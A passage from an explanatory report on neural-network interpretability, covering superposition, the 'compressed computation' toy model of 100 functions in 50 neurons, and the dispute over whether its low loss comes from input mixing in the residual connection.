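# Compressed computation toy models and the dispute over what they demonstrate

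## Sparse inputs, shared neurons and computation in superposition

Compressed computation is the apparent ability of a small neural network to compute more functions than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues introduced the term in January 2025 for a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 functions of its inputs. Researchers disagree about whether it does. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2025) argued that the network scores well because of an accidental mixing of the inputs in its training target. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reported that a different training objective produces a network that shares its neurons among all 100 functions.

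The dispute is within mechanistic interpretability, where researchers use a trained network's weights and internal signals to work out which algorithm it carries out. This would be much easier if every neuron responded to one recognisable thing in the input, but that seems to be rare in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They proposed that networks represent more features than they have neurons, which causes some interference between the features, and called this superposition.

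### Neurons, layers and features

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the result. In all the networks discussed here that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The bend at zero matters because the rest of the network only multiplies by weights and adds, and those operations alone cannot produce a bend.

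Most of the networks in the dispute have a single hidden layer. An encoder, the weight matrix W_in, turns the list of inputs x into one weighted sum per neuron. The neurons apply the ReLU, and a decoder, the matrix W_out, combines their values into the outputs:

ŷ = W_out · ReLU(W_in · x)

With 100 inputs, 50 neurons and 100 outputs, W_in is a 50 × 100 matrix and W_out is a 100 × 50 matrix. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's task, each output should equal the ReLU of the matching input, ŷ_i = ReLU(x_i). Some networks also have a residual connection, which adds the layer's input directly to its output, so that ŷ = x + W_out · ReLU(W_in · x). The neurons then only have to supply the difference, ReLU(x) − x.

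Each input variable is a feature and is usually zero. The feature probability p is the chance that a feature is non-zero, or active, in a sample. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set p = 0.02 and draw each active value uniformly between −1 and 1. With 100 independent features, two are active on average. About 13% of samples have no active features, 27% have one, 27% have two, and a third have three or more.

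Inputs with a low p are sparse. Elhage and colleagues defend the assumption of sparsity by pointing out that most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. It is still an open empirical question how many of the features inside real networks are sparse.

### Storing more features than dimensions

Suppose a layer's state h is a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. Each feature i has a direction w_i of length 1 in that space, and h is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value: h = x_1·w_1 + x_2·w_2 + … Projecting h onto w_i to read feature i gives x_i plus an interference term (w_i·w_j)·x_j for every other active feature j. These terms vanish when the directions are at right angles to one another, but an m-dimensional space can contain at most m such directions. Representation in superposition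 means storing more than m features despite the interference.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example with three directions at 120° to each other, so the dot product of any two is −½. The features are zero or positive, and a ReLU is applied to each reading.

- If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU removes the negative ones and the answer is exactly right.
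- If the first two are active, both with value 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The network identifies the right pair but reports each at half its size.
- If all three are active with equal values, the directions cancel and h = 0, the same state as for an empty input. No decoder of any kind can recover the features.

Elhage and colleagues found this triangle, along with pairs of opposite directions, pentagons and tetrahedra, in networks trained to compress and restore sparse inputs. When the features were dense, the networks represented only the most important ones, each in its own dimension.

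A case with two features and one dimension shows most clearly why sparsity changes the outcome. Shi and colleagues let each feature equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A network can store the first feature and always answer 0 for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it can store the two in opposite directions, +1 and −1, and use a ReLU to separate them. This fails only when both are active, which happens with probability p². Both answers are then wrong, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.02, it reduces the error from 0.02 to 0.0008, a factor of 25. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

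A neuron can respond to several features without superposition, so this alone doesn't establish it. If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and the features don't interfere. This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by overlap between feature directions, and also require that some decoder can still recover the features to a stated tolerance.

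### Computing more functions than neurons

Storing features only requires recovering their values, but a network layer also has to transform them. Computation in superposition means computing more non-linear functions of sparse features than the layer has neurons, within a tolerated error.

Computation in superposition is harder than storage because the ReLU acts on a sum. Suppose one neuron receives x_1 + x_2 and is used to compute both ReLU(x_1) and ReLU(x_2). When x_2 = 0, the neuron outputs ReLU(x_1), which is correct. When x_1 = 1 and x_2 = −1, it outputs 0, although ReLU(x_1) = 1. Even when only one feature is active, the neuron's value doesn't show which of the two outputs it belongs to.

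The usual remedy is to assign each feature a different combination of several neurons. Suppose each feature uses five neurons, any two features share at most one, and the decoder computes a feature's output by averaging its five neurons. If a single feature is active with value 1, its output is 1. Any feature that shares a neuron with it wrongly has an output of 1/5, and the rest have an output of 0. These errors become more common as more features are active. Active features that share a neuron can also cause errors, because the neuron applies its nonlinearity to their sum. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active at a time and small errors are tolerable.

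Elhage and colleagues trained for a small average error, but a network can have a modest average error while ignoring some of its functions completely. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) requires a linear readout to get every output right to within ε on every permitted input. A network that ignores some of its functions cannot meet this stricter standard, at least for small ε.

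Hänni and colleagues showed how to meet that standard for a Boolean task. The layer receives m inputs, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), with at most a fixed number on at a time, and must provide the AND of every pair, which is 1 only if both members are on. A single neuron can compute one AND exactly, as ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), so without sharing the layer needs one neuron per pair, or 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs. In the shared version, each input connects to each of the d neurons at random, with probability log²m/√d and weight 1. Every neuron has bias −1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of a pair, the decoder averages the roughly log⁴m neurons connected to both members. If both members are on, all of these neurons fire. If only one is on, a few may fire because another active input also connects to them, but the average stays small. The number of neurons required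 grows like a power of log m, while the number of pairs grows like m².

That comparison is for very large m. The theorem includes a factor of log⁸m, which Shi and colleagues put at about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. For 100 inputs the factor is nearly four million, but there are only 4,950 ANDs, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at the size of the toy models. It also covers only Boolean inputs, while the toy models use continuous ones. If anything carries over, it is the wiring pattern. Hänni and colleagues also proved that every pairwise AND can be read linearly from a wide enough layer with random weights. Finding a function with a linear probe therefore does not show that training put it there, or that the rest of the network uses it.

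*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, Apollo Research, 2024) extended the idea from AND gates to arbitrary small circuits. It embeds many small networks in one large network, provided that only a few of them receive a non-zero input at a time. Many neurons in the large network represent each neuron of a small one, and averaging over them recovers its value even when some are wrong. For T small networks with n parameters each, and k of them active at a time, the large network needs about k·T·n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Because the limit is on the number of weights, the large network can hold far more circuits than its neuron count would suggest.

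Some of that mathematics was wrong, because errors grew too fast from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) corrected it in *Circuits in Superposition 2* with a construction in which any two circuit neurons share at most one neuron of the large network. Layers of width D can then hold about D²/(z²d²) circuits of width d when z are active at once, again ignoring logarithms, so doubling z cuts the capacity to a quarter. The capacity for storage alone, without computation, grows exponentially in D.

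In their error analysis, the largest error arises when signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones and return as noise in the next layer. This error first appears in layer 2, so it does not affect toy models with one hidden layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore reserve the term "computation in superposition" for computation across multiple layers, whereas Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim apply it to a single layer. Even a perfect one-layer example would demonstrate only the easier version of the phenomenon.

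Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that an architecture of fixed depth and precision must have at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons to be able to compute any ordered list of m′ pairwise ANDs, given suitable weights. Ignoring the unstated constant, that is a few hundred neurons for 10,000 outputs. They also constructed networks that come close to this bound, so weights that compute in superposition exist. Neither the bound nor the construction shows whether training finds such weights.

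### Why researchers want a small trained example

People chose the weights in all of these constructions, and training may find quite different solutions. Bushnaq and Mendel note that their Apollo Research post concerns what networks can express, while what networks learn depends heavily on the biases of training. Few examples of computation in superposition have arisen through training, though Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that computes absolute values with shared neurons.

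A toy model has two advantages over a language model. First, it is small enough to inspect in full. A network with 100 inputs, 50 neurons and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so a researcher can plot them all, propose an algorithm, and build a second network by hand to see whether it performs as well. Second, the experimenter chooses the features and therefore knows what they are. In a language model, researchers must estimate the features before they can study what the network does with them, and a wrong estimate may go unnoticed.

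These two advantages make a toy model useful for testing interpretability methods. When a method splits a language model into parts, nobody has an independent list of the true parts to compare. Parameter decomposition methods, for example, split a trained network's weights into a sum of simple components, few of which are needed on any one input. The circuit constructions give some reason to hope for this, since the large network's weights there are a sum with one term per small circuit. Braun and colleagues built their 50-neuron network to test a method of this kind. If the network does not compute 100 functions, a method that reports 100 separate mechanisms in it would pass the test with a wrong answer.

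## The original model with 100 functions and 50 neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) chose this test case in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* because they suspected that networks trained on realistic tasks often compute more functions than they have neurons. In such a network, each function cannot have its own neuron.

### The network and its task

The input x has 100 features. Each is active with probability p = 0.01, and an active feature takes a uniformly random value between −1 and 1. On average, one feature is active per sample. About 37% of samples have no active features, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later used p = 0.02.

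The neurons don't receive these 100 numbers directly. An embedding matrix W_E first gives each feature a random direction of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and adds up the directions, each scaled by its feature's value. This sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the running total to which a layer adds its output. A single layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream through W_in, a 50 × 1,000 matrix, and adds its result back through W_out, a 1,000 × 50 matrix. The unembedding matrix W_U, which is W_E transposed, then reads each output along the direction of the matching feature:

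ŷ = W_U · W_E · x + W_U · W_out · ReLU(W_in · W_E · x)

Training changes only W_in and W_out. The embedding keeps its initial random values, partly because a fixed embedding makes it easier to calculate what a simple solution would score.

The target for each output is y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i), which is 2x_i for positive inputs and x_i for negative ones. The first term of the model's formula already supplies x_i, so the neurons have to supply ReLU(x_i). That first term is slightly noisy because 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly at right angles. Their dot products are about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so every active feature leaks around 3% of its value into each of the other 99 outputs. The mixing matrix in the later dispute describes this leakage.

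Braun and colleagues minimised the mean squared error with AdamW, a standard optimiser, on batches of 2,048 samples. They started the learning rate at up to 0.003, lowered it along a cosine curve, and used a weight decay of 0.01 to pull the weights towards zero.

### The loss of one neuron per function

A single neuron can compute one of the functions perfectly by reading x_i with weight 1 and writing to output i with weight 1. In the naive baseline, the 50 neurons do this for 50 features, and the other 50 outputs receive only what the residual connection carries. Braun and colleagues call this baseline monosemantic because each neuron handles only one feature.

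Its loss follows from a short integral, which *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* sets out. For an ignored feature the error is ReLU(x_i). When that feature is active, its value has density ½ on the interval from −1 to 1, so the expected squared error is

½ ∫ ReLU(x)² dx = ½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = ½ · ⅓ = 1/6 ≈ 0.1667

The error is zero when the feature is inactive, so the expected squared error over all samples is p/6. Dividing by p gives a loss per feature of 1/6. Half the features have this loss and the other half have none, so the average is 1/12, or 0.0833.

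The trained network reaches a loss of about 0.06, 28% lower than the naive solution, which gives each of 50 functions its own neuron and ignores the rest. The naive solution would need 64 neurons to do as well, since ignoring 36 of the 100 functions gives a loss of 0.36 × 1/6 = 0.06. This is the main reason for thinking that the network does something cleverer.

The naive loss of 0.0833 isn't quite comparable to the trained network's loss, because it assumes a residual connection without leakage. Each output collects leakage from 99 other features, with an average squared dot product of 1/1000 and an average squared value of 1/3 when active. If the neurons don't correct this leakage, it adds 99/3000, or 0.033, to the loss per feature. The naive solution would therefore have a loss of about 0.116 in the actual architecture without any adjustment. The trained network's loss of 0.06 is well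 below this and also below 0.0833. But 0.033 is more than half of the trained network's total loss, so it's hard to see how it could reach 0.06 by computing the ReLUs without also reducing the leakage. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* notes that the naive solution would need adjusting for the leakage, and keeps 0.0833 only as a reference line.

### Signs that the network computes every function

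The network might have reached a low average loss while still favouring some features. To check, Braun and colleagues gave it a one-hot input for each of the 100 features, with that feature set to 1 and all the others to 0, and overlaid the responses. They were approximately the same for every feature. The naive solution would instead give 50 correct responses and 50 outputs that lack the ReLU term.

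For a one-hot input on feature 42, an arbitrary choice, that feature's output was about 1.6 instead of the correct 2.0. The residual connection contributed 1.0, so the neurons supplied about 0.6 of the 1.0 they should have. Varying feature 42 while the other inputs stayed at zero gave a curve of roughly the right shape but systematically below the target. The other 99 outputs should be 0 for a one-hot input (the paper gives them as "close to 1.0", evidently a slip), but they contained some noise, mostly from the neurons rather than the residual connection.

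Their other piece of evidence is about the weights. Braun and colleagues define a neuron's contribution to feature i as the product of how strongly the neuron reads input i and how strongly it writes to output i:

contributions to feature i = (W_U[i,:] · W_out) ⊙ (W_in · W_E[:,i])

Here W_E[:,i] is the embedding direction of feature i, W_U[i,:] is the row that reads output i, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The result has 50 numbers, one per neuron. In the naive solution, the list for a computed feature has a single 1 and 49 zeros, and the list for an ignored feature is all zeros. In the trained network, several neurons contribute to each feature, and the same neurons also contribute to other features.

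*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found the same pattern in a simplified version of the network, with combinations of neurons representing each feature to around 70%. When the researchers trained on dense inputs instead, they got something close to the naive pattern, with 50 features represented almost fully by one neuron each and the other 50 hardly at all. So the network's shape alone doesn't produce the even spread.

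These observations make it likely that every feature has a route through the neurons, but they show little beyond that. The contribution formula follows only the path from input i to output i, so it doesn't show whether a neuron with a large contribution to feature 3 also writes just as strongly to outputs 17 and 58. It also leaves out the ReLU, so a purely linear network with the same weights would have the same contributions. One-hot inputs are the easiest case for shared neurons because no second feature is active to interfere, whereas in training about 42% of the samples with any active feature have at least two.

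### Why the output is too small

Multiplying W_out by a constant would raise the output for feature 42 from 1.6 to 2.0, matching the label. According to Braun and colleagues, the undershoot persists after training because this scaling would increase the overall squared-error loss.

The reason is the interference that comes with shared neurons: any constant that scales up the right answer scales up the unwanted signal in the other 99 outputs as well. Leave aside the leakage from the residual connection, and suppose that at full strength the neurons would give the correct ReLU for a single active feature. Let a be the average squared size of that correct answer, which is 1/6, and let b be the total squared interference in the other outputs. If the whole output of the neurons is multiplied by s, the expected squared error caused by one active feature is

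(1 − s)² · a + s² · b

The first term is the undershoot and the second is the interference. Their sum is smallest at s = a / (a + b), which is below 1 whenever there is any interference.

A response of 0.6 is the best choice if b is two thirds of a. Such a network would have a loss per feature of 0.111 at full strength, which is worse than the naive baseline, and 0.067 when scaled down to 0.6, which is better. A network that shares neurons can therefore beat one that ignores half its functions only by giving systematically wrong answers. The loss of 0.06 also comes from 100 rough approximations, whereas the naive solution computes 50 functions exactly and omits the other 50. Both networks would fail the stricter standard of Hänni and colleagues.

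The calculation assumes a size for the interference. It does not show whether 50 neurons can keep the interference as low as two thirds of the signal when the residual connection is clean. The score of 0.06 is evidence of computation in superposition only if they can.

### The same task in two layers

Braun and colleagues also trained a version with two layers of 25 neurons each. It still has 50 neurons for 100 functions, with the same embedding, residual stream width, target and training settings. The first layer reads the embedded input and adds its output to the residual stream. The second layer reads the sum, so it can respond to both the original input and the first layer's output. They wanted to test whether a decomposition method could recover a function whose neurons are in different layers.

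The trained network behaved much like the one-layer version, with similar responses to one-hot inputs. The neurons that contributed to a feature came from both layers. The researchers calculated these contributions by joining the two layers' weight matrices and applying the same formula. The formula counts only the direct path from the input through one neuron to the output, so it omits any signal that passes through a first-layer neuron and then a second-layer neuron.

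*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) added a three-layer version with 102 features and 17 neurons per layer, 51 in all. Each target in these networks still needs only one ReLU, so their function is no harder to compute than the original's. The layers can split the computation without using one another's results, so these networks don't test the kind of multi-layer computation that Linsefors and Bushnaq have in mind.

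### What the authors were unsure of

Braun and colleagues were unsure whether their model performed computation in superposition, so they chose the new term "compressed computation" to avoid confusion. "Computation in superposition" would have been the obvious name, because the model resembles the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, though the architecture and task differ. But superposition depends on sparse inputs, and Braun and colleagues suspected that their network's solutions depended on sparsity less than solutions using superposition should. Experiments to settle the question proved more complicated than expected, so they left it for later work.

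*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* reconstructs the original evaluation as testing each network only at the feature probability it was trained on. This partly explains why sparsity seemed to have little effect on the loss. Networks trained with p below about 0.05 spread their weights across all features, and do well on sparse inputs and worse on dense ones. Above about 0.2, training instead produces networks that devote one neuron to each of half the features, and these also beat the 0.0833 baseline on the dense inputs they were trained on. Evaluating one fixed network at many probabilities shows that its loss does depend on sparsity.

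Lee Sharkey, one of the co-authors, was still undecided in June 2025, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. He distinguished compressed computation from the theoretical construction of Bushnaq and Mendel and from the trained example of Elhage and colleagues. He said all three could be described as computing more functions than there are neurons, but there was "a fair bit of wiggle room in the words" once one turned them into mathematics. He also called the number 50 "somewhat arbitrary" and described experiments on sparsity by Stefan Heimersheim, a joint first author of the original paper, as inconclusive so far. Heimersheim later co-wrote both the paper that disputed the model and the 2026 paper with the fourth-power loss. Also in June 2025, Bushnaq and his co-authors wrote only that the model "seems to" achieve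 its better loss by using several neurons per function, and referred readers to the critical analysis in a footnote.

Braun and colleagues chose a residual stream width of 1,000 because the trained network beat the naive baseline there. They explained that narrower streams cause more interference and a worse loss, and a calculation supports this. At a width of 100, the interference would add 0.33 to the loss per feature if the neurons did nothing about it, which is twice the loss of a network that ignores all 100 ReLUs. At a width of 1,000, it would add a tenth as much.

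Beating the baseline was a condition for choosing this setting. That is reasonable when the goal is a test case for another method, but it weakens the result as evidence about neural networks. If leakage only makes the task harder, as the explanation implies, a network with no leakage should beat the baseline by the widest margin.

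## What 50 neurons can achieve under squared error

Without leakage through the residual connection, 50 neurons cannot get the loss per feature noticeably below 0.083, no matter how the computation is divided among them. No network of this size that only has to compute ReLUs can therefore reach the trained network's loss of 0.06, so the extra gain has to come from the leakage.

The derivation of the mixing matrix below comes from *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The loss formulas after it are original to this report unless a source is named, and they need only algebra and one standard result about random matrices.

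### The mixing matrix

Let w_i be the embedding direction of feature i, which is column i of W_E. The residual connection returns W_Eᵀ W_E x. Entry (i, j) of the 100 × 100 matrix W_Eᵀ W_E is the dot product w_i·w_j, which is 1 on the diagonal and typically about 0.03 in size, with either sign, everywhere else. Define

M = I − W_Eᵀ W_E

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The residual connection then returns x − Mx. The target is x + ReLU(x), so the neurons have to supply the difference:

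ReLU(x) + Mx

The main text of the paper writes W_E W_Eᵀ, which is the same matrix if the feature directions are the rows of W_E.

Suppose w_17 and w_58 have a dot product of 0.04. Whenever feature 17 has the value 1, the residual connection wrongly adds 0.04 to output 58. The neurons should subtract this, so the corresponding entry of M is −0.04.

The original network is therefore equivalent to a plain one-layer network without an embedding or residual connection, trained on the target ReLU(x) + Mx. Its encoder is the original encoder times W_E, and its decoder is W_Eᵀ times the original decoder. Both networks can represent the same functions, because 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent, which lets the original network reach any 50 × 100 encoder and any 100 × 50 decoder. Training could still proceed differently in the two networks, since weight decay acts on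 different matrices.

The paper calls the resulting targets "noisy labels", which is slightly misleading. M depends only on the embedding, which never changes, so feature 17, for example, disturbs output 58 by the same fraction of its value in every sample, and neurons can learn this. If the embedding changed from sample to sample, they could not learn the disturbance, and the leakage would add 0.033 to the loss of every solution.

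A reader made a similar point in the comments on *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, arguing that the neurons have to both compute the ReLUs and make up for the mess from the embedding, and that the second task makes the problem easier. The reply was that this holds only if the mess includes x, the input features themselves.

### The loss with one active feature

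Suppose exactly one feature j is active, with value x between −1 and 1. Let W_in = P − N, where P holds the encoder's positive entries and N holds the absolute values of its negative ones. The network has no biases, so its activations and output scale with |x|.

- If x is positive, the neurons' values are x times column j of P. The target is x times column j of I + M, so the error is x times column j of I + M − W_out P.
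- If x is negative, the neurons' values are |x| times column j of N. The ReLU part of the target is zero and the mixing part is −|x| times column j of M, so the error is −|x| times column j of M + W_out N.

Positive and negative values each contribute an average of 1/6 to x², by the same integral as in the naive baseline. Averaging over the 100 outputs and adding up the 100 features gives

L/p = (1/600) · ( ‖I + M − W_out P‖² + ‖M + W_out N‖² )

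where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The squared entries of M sum to 9.9, so the formula gives a loss of (100 + 9.9 + 9.9)/600, or 0.20, for a network with no working neurons. For the unadjusted naive solution it gives (50 + 9.9 + 9.9)/600, which matches the earlier 0.116.

It also gives the adjusted naive baseline, which the paper did not work out. If each of 50 neurons reads one feature but writes the best possible correction to all 100 outputs, the loss is about 0.108. That is a fairer comparison for the trained network than 0.0833. One neuron per feature does badly when there is mixing, so the trained network does need to share its neurons. But this doesn't show whether sharing would help with the ReLUs alone.

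### Without mixing, shared neurons can only tie

Set M = 0, so that the neurons only have to compute the ReLUs. The formula becomes

L/p = (1/600) · ( ‖I − W_out P‖² + ‖W_out N‖² )

The second term is at best zero. The first has a lower limit because the signal passes through only 50 neurons. The 100 × 100 matrix W_out P has rank at most 50, which means that it sends at least 50 mutually perpendicular directions to zero. The identity leaves those directions unchanged, so each of them contributes at least 1 to the squared difference. The first term is therefore at least 50, and

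L/p ≥ 50/600 = 0.0833

This is exactly the loss of the naive baseline. Shi and colleagues give the same limit for storage. A linear readout that recovers d equally variable features from m dimensions leaves an error of at least d − m, regardless of the feature directions.

Many other networks reach the limit. Suppose each neuron reads two features with weight 1 and writes half of its value to each of the two corresponding outputs. When one feature is 1 and the other is 0, both outputs are ½ instead of 1 and 0, so the squared error is ¼ + ¼ = ½. The naive solution has the same average error, because half the features have an error of 0 and the other half have an error of 1.

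Any encoder without negative entries has the same squared error as the naive baseline, as long as its 50 rows are linearly independent and the decoder is its pseudoinverse, the linear readout with the smallest squared error. W_out P is then a projection that keeps 50 directions and removes the other 50. The scheme of five neurons per feature from the first section is one example. Among these networks, squared error is the same whether they compute half the functions perfectly or all of them poorly. Under a fourth-power loss, the paired network's loss is a quarter of the naive one's.

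The limit also settles a question left open by the scaling argument: with a clean residual connection, 50 neurons can't keep the interference down to two thirds of the signal. If every feature's own output has full strength, the squared interference in the other outputs adds up to at least 100, or 1 per feature, which is as large as the signal. Shi and colleagues derive this bound for decoders that mirror the encoder, but it holds for any decoder. With interference equal to the signal, the best scaling factor is ½ and the loss is again 0.0833.

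### Samples with several active features

The calculation so far leaves out samples with two or more active features. A similar argument covers them without assuming anything about what the neurons compute. The output is always a linear combination of the 50 columns of W_out, so there are at least 50 perpendicular directions in which it is always zero, and the network misses the target's entire component in those directions.

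Each target ReLU(x_i) has a mean square of p/6 and a mean of p/4. In any direction, the target's mean square is then at least p/6 − p²/16. Adding this up over 50 directions, averaging over 100 outputs and dividing by p gives

L/p ≥ 1/12 − p/32

The limit is 0.0830 at p = 0.01 and 0.0827 at p = 0.02. Shared neurons might therefore beat the naive baseline, but by less than 1%, while the trained network beat it by 28%. The limit also applies to the version with two layers of 25 neurons, because its neurons write in at most 50 directions.

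The small allowance of p/32 is what the naive solution would gain by always answering p/4, the average target, for each function it ignores. The gain is larger when inputs are dense. According to the paper, the networks do well on dense inputs because they imitate a constant offset for the functions they ignore.

### Two calculations about storage

Another reader's comment on the same paper reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two ways to store T features in D dimensions. Here the features are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the readout is linear. The first way gives every feature a random direction, and the second stores D features exactly and answers the constant p for the rest. The mean squared errors are

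random directions: T·p / (T + D)

dropping features: p(1 − p)(T − D) / T

The comment puts the crossover at p = 0.2 for T = 100 and D = 50, but this looks like a sign error. Setting the two formulas equal gives T²/D² = (p − 1)/p, as the comment states, but the solution for these values is p = −⅓. The value 0.2 would solve the equation with (1 − p)/p on the right. As printed, the formulas give 0.667p for random directions and 0.5p(1 − p) for dropping features, so dropping features is better at every p between 0 and 1.

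Random directions do worse here because the formula assumes that the network reads each feature along its own direction and scales all the readings by the same factor. With the best linear readout, random directions would reach 0.5p, the same as dropping features without the constant offset.

The comment is still right that assigning each feature to one random neuron does as well as spreading it over many, because the error depends only on the average squared overlap between directions. The reader also doubted that a network computing ReLUs could do better than the best way of storing its outputs in 50 neurons. The argument about missing directions shows that it can't when there is no mixing.

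Linda, who co-wrote *Circuits in Superposition 2*, ran into the same question in her own experiments, and she and Phil worked on it in a July 2026 post. She had trained a network on more tiny circuits than it had neurons, with noise added to the inputs. She expected it to compromise between spreading each circuit over many neurons, which helps tell the circuits apart, and using few neurons, which lets in less noise. Instead, it used nearly as few neurons per circuit as it could.

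Their calculation covers inputs with exactly one active feature, equal to 1. Dropping features, letting several features share one neuron, and using the best arrangements for three features in two dimensions or four in three all give the same squared error. Three features in two dimensions, for example, form a triangle. If the readout has scale c, the active feature's error is (1 − c)² and the other two have an error of (c/2)² each. The total is smallest at c = ⅔, where it is ⅓. Dropping one of three features also gives an average error of ⅓.

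Linda and Phil suspected that every embedding ties in this way if it uses all the dimensions and has the best readout, but they had no proof they trusted. The rank argument proves it by showing that, with one active feature, the best linear readout of any rank-D embedding leaves an average error of (T − D)/T, which is ⅓ for the triangle and ¼ for the tetrahedron. Linda and Phil do not expect an exact tie with two or more active features.

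Their small experiments fit this. When they trained linear networks with squared error to store three, four or five features in two dimensions, the arrangements varied widely between runs, and feature directions often nearly coincided. When solutions have equal loss, the starting weights or some small extra pressure can determine which one the network learns. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, trained with squared error and no mixing, learned the naive solution.

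### Why mixing lowers the loss

With M = 0, all 100 output directions are equally important, so it doesn't matter which 50 the network gives up. With mixing, giving up some directions adds less squared error than giving up others.

The matrix M is symmetric, so it has 100 perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it only scales by a factor λ, the eigenvalue. For positive inputs, the neurons have to reproduce I + M, which multiplies each of these directions by 1 + λ. Leaving out a direction adds (1 + λ)² to the squared error. The error is smallest when the neurons reproduce the 50 directions with the largest λ and leave out the other 50, where λ is mostly negative and the added error is mostly below 1.

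Negative inputs also add to the loss. Suppose N = 0, so that the encoder has no negative entries. Training roughly produces this, since the paper reports that W_in is mostly non-negative. A single negative input then activates no neurons, so nothing corrects the leakage. The second term of the loss formula is ‖M‖².

An estimate needs the eigenvalues. Take a random symmetric M whose entries have a typical size s, and write r = 10s. By Wigner's semicircle law, the eigenvalues of a large matrix of this kind are spread between −2r and 2r with a density shaped like a semicircle. Their mean square is r², and the negative half averages −8r/(3π), or −0.85r. The two terms are then

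‖I + M − W_out P‖² ≈ 50 · (1 − 1.70r + r²)

‖M‖² ≈ 100r²

and the loss per feature is

L/p ≈ (0.5 − 0.85r + 1.5r²) / 6

Mixing lowers the loss by an amount proportional to s and raises it by an amount proportional to s², so a little mixing always helps. The loss falls in a nearly straight line from 0.0833, reaches a minimum of about 0.063 at s ≈ 0.028, then rises again, passing 0.0833 at s ≈ 0.057. In the paper's experiments, the measured loss is also lowest near s = 0.03.

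### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate assumes one active feature, 100 eigenvalues that follow a law for very large matrices, and an encoder with no negative entries. Negative entries could lower the loss by correcting some of the leakage on negative inputs. But 50 non-negative rows may not be able to pick out the 50 best directions, or may do so only with weights that work badly when several features are active, which would raise the loss. Finding the best non-negative encoder for a given matrix is called semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, and the paper uses it to build a baseline whose loss is below 0.0833 but not below the trained network's.

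The argument about missing directions avoids most of these assumptions. It gives a floor that holds for any 50 neurons, whatever they compute:

L/p ≥ (0.5 − 0.85r + r²) / 6

The floor still relies on the semicircle, and when several features are active it drops by the same p/32 as before. There may be no network that reaches it.

| Size of the entries of M (s) | Estimate with no negative encoder entries | Floor for any 50 neurons |
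|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| 0.02 | 0.065 | 0.062 |
| 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| 0.04 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.054 |

The original network has s = 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032. At that value the estimate is 0.064 and the floor is 0.055, so the trained network's 0.06 lies between them. The entries of its M are not independent, because they all come from the same embedding, and M's eigenvalues follow the lopsided Marchenko–Pastur distribution instead of a semicircle. Using that distribution raises the estimate to 0.065 and the floor to 0.057, and 0.06 is still between them.

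The estimate also predicts how strongly the neurons respond to a single active feature. The average diagonal entry of the best W_out P is 0.5 + 0.42r, which is 0.63 in the original network. Braun and colleagues measured about 0.6 for feature 42, where the correct response was 1. Without mixing, the average response in the best networks would be 0.5.

If M is random but not symmetric, the benefit should be smaller. Only the symmetric part of M changes the loss associated with a direction in proportion to s, and its entries are smaller by a factor of √2, so the loss should initially fall about 30% less steeply.

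The curve also explains why the width of the residual stream mattered so much to Braun and colleagues. The entries of M have size one over the square root of the width, so the minimum at s = 0.028 corresponds to a width of about 1,250, and the point where the loss rises above the naive baseline corresponds to roughly 300. Very wide streams have almost no leakage, so their loss should return to 0.083. The online version of the paper that disputes the model calls it a coincidence that a width of 1,000 gives nearly the best amount of mixing. This is only partly a coincidence, because Braun and colleagues wanted a width at which the network beat the naive baseline, which requires a suitable amount of mixing under squared error.

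## Experiments that vary or remove the mixing of inputs

The limit of 0.083 holds for every network with 50 neurons and no mixing, but it doesn't show what a trained network does when there is mixing. To find out, Jai Bhagat, Sara Molas-Medina, Giorgi Giglemiani and Stefan Heimersheim trained networks with many different mixing matrices. They published the results as *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, first online in June 2025 and then at a NeurIPS workshop.

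### Four mixing matrices

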